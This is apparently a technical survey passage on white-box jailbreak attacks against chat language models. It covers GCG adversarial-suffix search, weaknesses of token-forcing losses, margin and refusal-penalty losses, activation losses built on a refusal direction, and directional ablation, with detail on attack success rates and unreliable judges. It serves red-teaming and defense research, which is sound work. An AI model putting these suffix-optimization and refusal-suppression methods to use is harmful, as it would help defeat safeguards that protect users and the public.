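# Attacks on language models that optimize hidden activations instead of output words

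## How chat models refuse and how adversarial suffixes are found

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most programs that search for jailbreaks score a candidate prompt by how likely it makes certain output words, usually an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". Others score it by the model's hidden activations, the numbers the model computes before it produces those words. The question is whether scoring by activations makes the attacks stronger, especially against defenses that also work by changing or reading activations.

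### Tokens, layers and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta that turns up in much of this literature, has a vocabulary of 32,000. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the prompt (4,096 numbers, in this case) and then passes the vectors through a stack of 32 layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a token's position from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives; each computes an update and adds it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

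$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $a$ is the update from attention and $m$ the update from the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the idea of the residual stream for this running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation, or hidden state, of one token at one layer. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts over.

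A model trained only on internet text will continue a harmful text as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further, typically on ratings of its replies by people or by another model, to make the preferred replies more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) notes that this safety training often gives a model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines. The model may well still be able to write the harmful text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such training as an after-the-fact repair of a model that could already produce the content.

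Chat software wraps the user's message in a template before passing it to the model. The developer's instructions come before the message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after it. The model reads all of this as a single string of tokens, and an ordinary user controls only the message in the middle.

### Token forcing

The attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 leaves the harmful request as it stands and adds a string of tokens after it, the adversarial suffix. To search for a good suffix, a program needs a number to minimize, the attack loss. Theirs measures how unlikely the model finds one fixed opening of the reply:

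$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the template and suffix, and $x^\star$ is the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. Token forcing minimizes this loss, which reaches zero when the model assigns probability one to each of those tokens.

The target covers only the opening of the reply because a complete harmful answer would fit a single request and fix one wording among the many the model might prefer. The first token alone is too little. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could produce a "Sure" with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. Their target therefore repeats the request, as in "Sure, here is a guide to picking a lock", and leaves the rest of the reply open. This approach assumes that a model that starts this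 way will go on to answer, and later work on activation losses is largely motivated by cases where it does not.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

This loss is hard to minimize because tokens are discrete. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ possible values, and a program can't move between them in small continuous steps that gradually lower the loss. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search procedure from the same paper, repeats four steps.

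1. Compute a gradient. Write the token at suffix position $i$ as a one-hot vector $e_{x_i}$, as long as the vocabulary, with a one at that token's entry and zeros elsewhere. The model's first operation multiplies this vector by its table of token vectors, so the loss is a differentiable function of it, and one backward pass through the model gives $g_i = \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}$, with one entry for each vocabulary token. To a first approximation, replacing the current token with token $v$ changes the loss by $g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$.
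2. Make a shortlist. The second term is the same for every $v$, so the most promising replacements are the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries in $g_i$. Zou and colleagues took 256 at each position.
3. Evaluate a batch. With 20 positions the shortlists contain 5,120 single-token swaps. The program draws 512 of them at random and runs the model on each resulting prompt to get its true loss.
4. Choose greedily. The prompt with the lowest loss in the batch becomes the new starting point. The original experiments ran 500 rounds.

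The third step is needed because the approximation in the first is crude. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change toward another token, but a swap replaces the whole token, so the estimate can easily be wrong. Testing every swap by running the model would take 640,000 runs per round, compared with 512 using the shortlist. The published rule compares candidates only with one another, so the loss can also rise between rounds. Even with the shortlist, GCG is slow. Mazeika and colleagues report that it takes 20 minutes for one prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, using an A100 graphics processor.

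The procedure can also search for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. The program adds up the losses and gradients over several requests, and adds a new request only once the suffix succeeds on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix over 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to succeed, was 84% on the new requests. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in choosing one position per round before it samples replacements, reached 35% with the same batch size. On Vicuna-7B, a weaker target, both methods reached 98%. These results are from 2023 and cover small models, and they are now useful mainly for showing how much a minor change to the search can improve an attack.

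### The search and the loss are separate parts

The four steps work with any loss that is differentiable with respect to the prompt's one-hot vectors, because the search uses only the loss's value and gradient. The loss can therefore be computed from the model's activations, in which case it is called an activation loss. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) keeps the GCG loop but uses losses computed from the residual stream. These losses do not refer to the reply, so the attack needs no target string, and the attacker still changes only the prompt.

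It is also possible to change the optimizer and keep the loss fixed. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) built an open-source toolkit in which the model, loss, optimizer and input template can each be swapped. In one experiment they ran 14 optimizers with the same token-forcing loss against four open models, using 15 harmful instructions, three random seeds for each and the same cap on computation. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, behind two variants. PAL, which makes small changes to how candidates are sampled, ranked about 3, and MAC, which adds momentum to the gradient, ranked about 3.5. A method that replaces the gradient with random numbers ranked about 5, roughly level with GCG. This suggests that trying many candidates accounts for a good part of GCG's success, and the gradient for less than one might think. The ranking by loss also agreed closely with the ranking by jailbreak success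 (a rank correlation of 0.90).

Comparing a new loss and a new optimizer together against plain GCG does not show that the loss is better, because the optimizer alone could account for the difference.

### What the attacker can touch

Jailbreak papers also differ in what they allow the attacker to see and change, so success in one setting may be weak evidence of success in another.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to a model's parameters, gradients and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only inputs and outputs. GCG is a white-box attack whether its loss is computed on output words or hidden activations. In white-box prompt search, the attacker can read everything inside the model but submits only text, and the finished prompt would work for anyone who typed it.

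That last property makes transfer possible, where an attacker finds a prompt on an open model and sends it to another model, perhaps a closed commercial one. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on 388 requests. At least one of several suffixes worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the results show how much transfer can vary between targets. Transfer also improved at first during optimization and then declined, while the loss on the open models was still slowly falling. Zou and colleagues thought it important to optimize over several requests and several models, but *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG suffix can transfer even when it comes from one model and one request. Success on the open model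 therefore doesn't establish whether a suffix will transfer, so researchers have to test it on the target model.

Embedding-space attacks use gradient descent to adjust the input vectors directly instead of searching over tokens. This is a much easier problem because the vectors can take any value, but the resulting vectors generally correspond to no token, so nobody can type them into a chat window. Cakar and colleagues use the term "projection gap" for the performance lost when a program rounds such vectors to real tokens. This gap can be large. In the 2023 experiments, PEZ and GBDA, two methods that optimize continuous quantities and map them back to tokens, never produced the exact target string on either Vicuna or Llama-2. These two methods count as prompt search because they end in real tokens. A successful embedding-space attack shows that the model can still produce the harmful text,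 but not whether any typed prompt could elicit it.

An attacker can also leave the prompt unchanged and edit the model directly, either by changing activations while it runs or by permanently changing its weights. One such edit, directional ablation, removes each activation's component along the refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Only someone who runs the model on their own hardware can do this, and they could also retrain it. For prompt attacks, directional ablation serves mainly as a benchmark, because attackers who use activation losses are often, in effect, trying to get the same result through the prompt alone.

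### Test sets and judges

Measuring an ASR requires a list of harmful requests and a judge. Work on suffixes most often uses the lists AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, from the GCG paper, has 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. Most later work uses the instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviors, of which 400 are text only: 200 resemble AdvBench's instructions, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with a passage of context that makes the request more specific. The context is meant to make answers harder to find online. When one of HarmBench's authors spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 sampled requests from each set, they found answers to half of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual sample. AdvBench is still used, for instance in *RedDarwin* (2026), a paper on automated jailbreaks.

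For a behavior $y$, an attack $g$ that produces prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a model $f$ that writes $T$ tokens of reply, Mazeika and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where the judge $c$ returns one for a success and zero otherwise. The formula is trivial and the trouble is all in $c$.

The oldest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the strings used in GCG-style evaluation, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I cannot" and "illegal". A reply with none of them counts as a successful attack, even if it is gibberish, and a complete set of harmful instructions counts as a failure if it mentions that the activity is illegal. When Mazeika and colleagues tested this method on random harmless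 paragraphs, it classified 28.2% of them correctly and labeled the rest as jailbreaks. They also found that the length of the reply, which earlier papers had not standardized, could change the attack success rate measured by phrase matching by up to 30%.

Classifier judges read the reply instead. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built one from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *Llama Guard* (2023). They labeled 13,997 prompts and replies, trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for evaluation. Llama Guard receives a list of harm categories and a conversation, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, has the narrower task of deciding whether the reply carries out the particular behavior in question. An honest attempt counts even if the code has bugs, because the aim is to measure willingness rather than competence.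 Vague replies and harmful text on other subjects do not count.

Mazeika and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels of model replies. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels 69.9% of the time, Llama Guard 66.9%, a GPT-4 judge 88.4% and their own classifier 93.2%. Llama Guard's agreement was low partly because it checks whether a reply is unsafe, while the human labels record whether the reply carries out the requested behavior. A reply can be unsafe without answering the request, or can carry out a behavior on HarmBench's list that none of Llama Guard's categories covers.

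Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set and compared each judge's verdicts with the majority of three human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's "successes" that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of the replies people called harmful that the judge caught. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures, which also imply that people called about 45% of the replies harmful.

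| Judge in Gao's test | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a short rubric | 0.810 | 0.648 | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short rubric | 0.940 | 0.174 | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a short rubric | 0.889 | 0.059 | about 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same replies can therefore make an attack appear to work half the time or hardly at all. The three general-purpose judges here are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the bottom rows show how a careless choice of judge can affect results and should not be taken to represent language-model judges in general. *RedDarwin* used a stronger judge that scores replies from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a success. Two people who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 95% and 96% of them. However, *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defense paper, compared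 several language-model judges and found only moderate correlation between any two.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of automated judges. It collected more than 6,400 human labels on replies to five kinds of attack on four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four established judges, including the HarmBench classifier and a later version of Llama Guard, did only slightly better than chance. I would not read that as the error rate of an ordinary evaluation.

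The researchers labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, but the doubtful cases that remain determine which of two attacks ranks higher. Best-of-N, an attack that resamples slightly garbled versions of a request up to 10,000 times, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in one of the paper's comparisons and the lowest after a correction for false positives. With that many tries, an attack will eventually get a harmless reply that the judge flags as harmful.

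Repeated tries can make ASRs impossible to compare even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judges measure it validly. A rate that counts one reply per request is a different quantity from one that counts the best of many replies, much as a two-year survival rate in medicine is different from a three-year rate.

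Attack success is also harder to measure against defenses that act on activations. Circuit breakers, which train a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, tend to make the model produce garbled text when an attack gets through. Phrase matching would count much of this text as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test judges on garbled text, but warns that such text may further reduce their accuracy.

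## Why attacks moved from target words to hidden activations

An attack's success depends on the whole reply, but token forcing scores only the opening words. Researchers have documented several ways the score can fail to reflect whether an attack succeeds, and these failures are the main argument for computing the loss from activations. Some of them also have simpler fixes that don't use activations, which weakens the argument somewhat.

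### The forced words, then a refusal

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, give an example in which Llama-2 began its reply with the target sentence, which promised a step-by-step guide, then said the act was illegal and dangerous, and refused. Because the loss covers only the target, it can be close to zero for a reply like this. Thompson and Sklar also found that the search often produces prompts that contain part of the target, which the model simply repeats. Copying lowers the loss quickly but does little to reduce the model's tendency to refuse, and Llama-2 was especially prone to begin with the target and then refuse when given such prompts.

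Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *AdvPrefix*, with 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. They labeled the replies by hand and counted a success only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but tended to begin with the target and then stop short or write something useless. One reply to a request about planting a bomb gave gardening advice. Attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more useless replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

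Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the target instead of searching for a suffix that would produce it. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, which anyone who runs the model can do, and it corresponds to a loss of zero on the target. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. The comparison slightly understates what suffixes can do, since a suffix stays in the prompt and can keep influencing the reply after the opening. Still, the result suggests that a better optimizer would not have made this target effective.

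### A lower loss with a worse suffix

The loss can also be wrong about whether the model will write the target at all. Suppose the target has 20 tokens and the model always picks its most probable next token, as in many of these experiments. Suffix A gives the first target token a probability of 0.05, with most of the remainder on the first word of a refusal, and gives each later target token 0.99. Suffix B gives all 20 tokens 0.8. Their losses are

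$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\ln 0.05 - 19\ln 0.99 \approx 3.2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = -20\ln 0.8 \approx 4.5.$$

GCG would keep A. With A the model refuses, and with B it writes the target word for word.

In *Don't Say No* (2024), Zhou, Huang and colleagues call this problem token shift and blame it for much of GCG's inconsistency. They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured how often each one worked. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one in the final batch had the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) shows the same pattern for one request on Llama-2, where many suffixes tried during the search would have worked despite their higher losses.

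An attack can also succeed when the reply doesn't contain the target string. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) attacked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only 6 of the 37 successful replies repeated the target. Some had "here's" where the target had "here is", and others skipped the preamble. This matters more when a program optimizes one suffix for many requests. In attacks on image classifiers, an image that already fools the classifier adds very little to the loss. But a request that the suffix has already broken can keep adding to a token-forcing loss, as *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) points out, so the search keeps working on requests it has already solved.

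### Targets the model would hardly ever write

Most attacks use the same kind of opening for every model, whatever that model's habits are. Thompson and Sklar gave Llama-3-8B a plain request for bomb-making instructions and looked up the probabilities of two possible first words. "Here" had a probability of $4\times10^{-6}$ and "Sure" had $8\times10^{-15}$. As contributions to the loss, these are

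$$-\ln(4\times10^{-6}) \approx 12.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln(8\times10^{-15}) \approx 32.5.$$

Both "Sure, here" and "Here" are bad starting points, but requiring "Sure" adds 20 units of loss, which makes the target 500 million times less likely. This doesn't help the attacker, since a reply that starts with "Here" is just as useful. When Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" and reran GCG on Llama-3, the search reached lower losses and the attack succeeded more often.

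A single space in the target can change how often an attack succeeds. Llama-2 nearly always begins its replies with a space token, which the original GCG code left out of the target. When Sitawarin and colleagues added the space and changed nothing else, GCG's success rate on Llama-2 rose from 56% to 76%. They counted an attack as successful when the model reproduced the target exactly, so the gain shows that the search became easier but is weaker evidence about harmful replies.

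Zhu and colleagues turned this into a general method. They have models without safety training write many possible openings for each request, then keep those that have a fairly high probability under the target model and lead to full answers when prefilled. On Llama-3, changing only the target string to these openings raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70%. The rate reached 80% when the program could write the whole prompt instead of a suffix. If an activation loss beats GCG with the target "Sure, here is", much of its advantage may therefore come from GCG's weak target string.

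### Suffixes that work better on other requests

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) report surprising evidence against token forcing in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried all 50 resulting suffixes on every request (2,500 combinations), with a version of Llama Guard as the judge. On all five models, a single well-chosen suffix worked better across the 50 requests than the suffixes made for each one.

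| Model attacked | Each request with its own suffix | Best single suffix on all 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 22% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 20% | 92% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 54% | 80% |

Huang and colleagues picked the best suffix using the same 50 requests on which they scored it, which inflates the figures in the right-hand column. The effect seems small, since the best Llama-2 suffix still worked on 80% of a new set of 50 harmful requests.

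They argue that this result would be mathematically impossible if GCG had found the optimal suffix for each request. That is true only if the suffix with the lowest loss is also the most likely to work, which the results above give good reason to doubt. The result could come from a problem with the search, the loss, or both.

The simplest explanation is luck in the search. GCG samples its candidates at random, and when Huang and colleagues restarted it with ten different seeds, the suffixes varied widely in how many requests they worked on. The right-hand column takes the best of 50 runs, while the left-hand column uses only one run per request. A fairer comparison would also generate 50 suffixes for each request individually. *Breadth Beats Depth* offers some support for this explanation, because its method explores a broader pool of suffixes, selects among them at the end, and gets higher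 success rates in less time. However, it also ranks the suffixes with a new loss that concentrates on the hardest requests, which may account for part of the improvement.

How well a suffix works also depends on the request used to make it. Over ten runs, suffixes from the five best source requests did significantly better than those from the five worst, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

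Huang and colleagues also suspect that the loss is badly conditioned, which roughly means that its gradient is a poor guide to good suffixes, so a greedy search gets stuck at a bad one. The loss for another request, with a different target string, might lead the search to a better suffix. They compare this to image classifiers whose defenses make gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier more robust.

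Luck alone gives no reason for a randomly chosen suffix to work better on average than the request's own suffix, so such a result would be evidence of bad conditioning. Huang and colleagues report this result, but their appendix seems to show the opposite. It lists an average score per suffix for each of the five models, and on any plausible reading of the units, all five are well below the success rates of suffixes used on their own requests. The case for bad conditioning is therefore weaker than the case for a noisy search.

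A suffix made for one request can work on dozens of others, so it probably does something more general than produce one particular sentence. Huang and colleagues guessed that such suffixes switch off refusal itself, so they built a loss called IRIS that also penalizes activations along the refusal direction.

### Repairs that stay with the output

Other researchers kept the loss on the model's output and tried to fix it there. *Don't Say No* adds a penalty for refusing, on the grounds that refusals are much more predictable than harmful answers. The attacker lists stock phrases such as "sorry, i cannot", and the loss rises with the probability of these phrases at each point in the reply:

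$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}.$$

For a refusal token with probability $q$, the penalty is $-\log(1-q)$, which goes to zero as $q$ does. Reversing the sign of the usual loss would instead give $\log q$, which falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero and could outweigh the other term. The loss with the $-\log(1-q)$ penalty clearly beat plain GCG on Llama-2, while both methods succeeded almost every time on Vicuna and Mistral.

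The affirmative term still has a fixed target. Zhou and colleagues try to correct token shift by giving early tokens more weight, with weights that fall from about 1 at the start to 0.5 at the end. But as printed, their formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight, and taking the logarithm turns the weights into an added constant that can't affect the search. The method makes sense only if the weights multiply the log-probabilities.

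*TAO-Attack* (2026) addresses the Llama-2 example above more directly. Its loss rewards the target and penalizes a refusal that comes immediately after it. The program collects refusals beforehand by sending the model the request with random suffixes, then uses them one at a time. The penalty is the $\log q$ kind, which has no lower limit.

Margin losses fix the problem with suffixes A and B. They use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $l_{i,j}$ is the logit of token $j$ at position $i$ of the reply, and $y_i$ is the target token there, the loss is

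$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_i \max\Big(0,\; \max_{j\neq y_i} l_{i,j} - l_{i,y_i} + \kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the version in *PAL*, a token stops contributing to the loss once it is the model's top choice. Suffix B then has a loss of zero and suffix A does not, so the loss ranks them correctly. Cakar and colleagues set $\kappa$ above zero, which requires the target token to beat every other token by a margin. Sitawarin and colleagues combined the margin loss with the leading space and a more careful search. Optimizing for one request at a time, they reached 80% on Llama-2 after 500 steps and 94% after 1,000, while plain GCG stayed at 56%. These are again rates of exact reproduction, and a margin loss does not stop a model from writing the target and then refusing.

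All of these losses still use a target string. An attack based on REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, instead rewards whole replies that a judge rates as harmful.

### What an activation loss is

An activation loss replaces the target string with a condition on the model's hidden states. In general form,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_{\ell\in\Lambda}\sum_{i\in P} D\big(h_i^{(\ell)}(x),\, t_i^{(\ell)}\big),$$

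where $x$ is the prompt and $t_i^{(\ell)}$ is the target for the activation $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$. The attacker has to choose the layers $\Lambda$, the token positions $P$, the targets and the measure of distance $D$.

The attacker can compute the loss at a single layer or add it up over all of them. If the loss uses only layer 14 of 32, for instance, the program can stop computing there, so each candidate takes less compute to test. But the loss then doesn't constrain the later layers, which might still turn the activation into a refusal.

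The attacker has to choose which token positions the loss covers. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request it follows, and a loss over "all positions" acts only on the suffix and what comes after it. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because its activation can draw on the whole prompt and the model predicts the first word of the reply directly from it. The attacker can also use positions in the reply, but must then supply some reply text, which makes the attack partly dependent on a target string again.

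The target can be a particular vector, such as the activation of another model that complies with the same request. Thompson and Sklar use a copy of the model retrained to comply. The target can also be a condition on only one direction, for example that the activation should have no component along the refusal direction. This condition leaves the rest of the activation free to vary.

Squared Euclidean distance is the obvious choice for matching an activation to a target vector. For a direction, the attacker can minimize either the activation's projection onto it or the square of that projection. The square is lowest when the projection is zero, while the projection itself keeps falling as the activation moves further in the opposite direction.

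Steering methods such as directional ablation set the activations directly. A prompt attacker can only search for tokens that produce similar activations, and such tokens may not exist. So if editing activations stops a model from refusing, we can't conclude that any prompt could do the same.

As with token forcing, an attack can reach a low activation loss without making the model produce a harmful answer. Cakar and colleagues' suffix that scored best on phrase matching avoided stock refusals on 91% of test requests, but the HarmBench classifier labeled only 1% of the replies as carrying out the request.

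### The same idea in image models

Attacks on image classifiers went through a similar change years earlier. Most of them altered an image slightly to make the classifier give it a wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead made the network's internal features for one image, the source $I_s$, match those for a second image, the guide $I_g$:

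$$\min_I \;\lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert I - I_s\rVert_\infty < \delta.$$

Here $\phi_k$ gives the network's features at layer $k$, and $\delta$ limits how much any pixel can change, usually to 10 out of 255. In the terms above, this is an activation loss with one layer, a target vector and squared Euclidean distance.

The loss contains no label, but in a test on 100 random pairs of images, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's. By several statistical measures, the altered image's features resembled those of natural images near the guide, while attacks that aimed only at a wrong label produced more unusual features. A defense that looks for suspicious activations may therefore detect an attack on the output but miss an attack on the activations.

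The analogy with image classifiers is imperfect because pixels can change by tiny amounts and tokens can't. Sabour and colleagues could therefore use ordinary continuous optimization, which isn't possible with tokens. A classifier also gives its answer once, while a language model computes new activations for every word it writes, so its response can change at many points.

Sabour and colleagues also found that the method worked almost as well at some layers of networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so being able to match features doesn't show that the features mean anything. The method often failed at a late feature layer of a network that had been trained further on a narrow set of images, although matching the same network's final class scores still worked. They suspected that the extra training had distorted the features, so that distance at that layer was no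 longer a useful loss.

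## Losses that suppress the refusal direction

A suffix may be able to stop a model from refusing without reproducing a whole activation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues edited the activations of 13 chat models and found that one direction in each largely controls whether the model refuses. Others then built an activation loss from this direction and used it to search for prompts with the same effect as the edits.

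### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues start with 128 harmful requests, taken from AdvBench and similar lists, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They run the model on each request and record its activations at the template tokens that follow the user's message. By then the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For each of these positions $i$ and each layer $\ell$, they average the activations over each set and subtract:

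$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x).$$

Subtracting the averages roughly cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being short instructions in English. What remains reflects any differences between the sets, which could include their topics as well as the model's decision to refuse. To remove more of the topic, some later work uses matched pairs, such as a request about hacking a database and one about securing it. The length $\lVert r\rVert$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$ is the unit vector in the direction of $r$.

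This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160. To compare them cheaply, Arditi and colleagues use the fact that a model tends to begin its refusals with the same token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability of such tokens at the start of the reply, the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ are a quick measure of refusal that needs no generated text. They then test each candidate on 32 further requests of each kind and choose the one whose removal lowers the log-odds most on harmful requests, subject to three conditions:

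- Adding the candidate to harmless requests must make a refusal more likely than not.
- Removing it on harmless requests must hardly change the model's next-token probabilities (a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.1).
- It must come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the end of the network a direction may simply stand for the word "I", and removing it would block the word without affecting the decision.

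The refusal direction chosen for Llama-2-7B came from layer 14 of 32, at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, it came from layer 12, five tokens from the end. Across the 13 models, the chosen layer ranged from about a quarter to just over three quarters of the way through the model.

Huang and colleagues computed candidate refusal directions for Llama-3-8B at various layers and in various ways. When they removed these directions from the model, the attack success rate on AdvBench requests ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the direction. Average activations alone therefore don't determine a model's refusal direction, and researchers have to search among candidates for one that works. This search selects directions that work well when someone edits the activations directly, which may not be the directions a suffix can influence most easily.

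### Removing it and adding it

In symbols, directional ablation is

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h).$$

Arditi and colleagues remove the refusal component at every layer, after both the attention and the feed-forward update, and at every token position, including those of the reply. Editing one layer might not be enough, since later layers could write the component back. In the reverse experiment, they add the full vector, $h \leftarrow h + r$, only at the layer it came from. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the change carries forward to later layers.

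The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Before any edit, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another standard list. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often, and Llama Guard 2 labeled many of the replies unsafe. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless Alpaca instructions. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body.

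These experiments show that the direction has a causal effect on refusal, but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Removing a representation of danger would also stop a model from refusing, and adding one would make it refuse harmless requests, such as a question about yoga. This ambiguity matters more for a prompt attack than for an edit, because a suffix can also make a request seem harmless by changing what it seems to ask for.

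An attacker can make the removal permanent by subtracting the component along $\hat r$ from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, which is mathematically equivalent. Prompt attacks can still have a higher ASR than the edited model. On 159 HarmBench requests, the edited Qwen-7B had an ASR of 79%, the same as GCG with a separate suffix for each request. The edited Llama-2-7B reached only 23% with its default system prompt, below GCG's 35%, but 80% without a system prompt. Llama-2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but its wording doesn't fully explain this gap, because the edited Qwen-7B's ASR barely changed when Arditi and colleagues gave it the same prompt.

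Researchers have since found the effect in other architectures, as well as ways to weaken it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), removing a direction mapped from Mamba, a model without attention, gave a 60% attack success rate on Mistral, compared with 27% for a random direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to vary how it begins its refusals can make directional ablation less effective. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction captures all of refusal.

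### Ordinary suffixes already suppress it

If suffixes found by token forcing already suppress the refusal direction, it makes sense to optimize for that directly. Arditi and colleagues tested for this suppression in Qwen-1.8B-Chat, using one adversarial suffix that worked on the model. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with the random string, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

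They also traced the change to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the text of the request. With the suffix present, they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the direction fell sharply. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) shows a similar case in which a failed suffix left a head's attention on the harmful verb and a successful one moved it to an innocuous word.

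This result is suggestive, but it comes from one suffix on one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. A low value at the last token could also be a by-product of not refusing. Earlier work found that suffixes barely changed a related direction for harmfulness, which suggests that a model may stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful.

### Squared, signed and cosine losses

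All the losses in this family start from the projection $\hat r^\top h$, which measures how far an activation $h$ points along the refusal direction. They differ in what they count as a good value. In the simplest case, with one layer and one position, the options are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}} = (\hat r^\top h)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{signed}} = \hat r^\top h, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cosine}} = \frac{\hat r^\top h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

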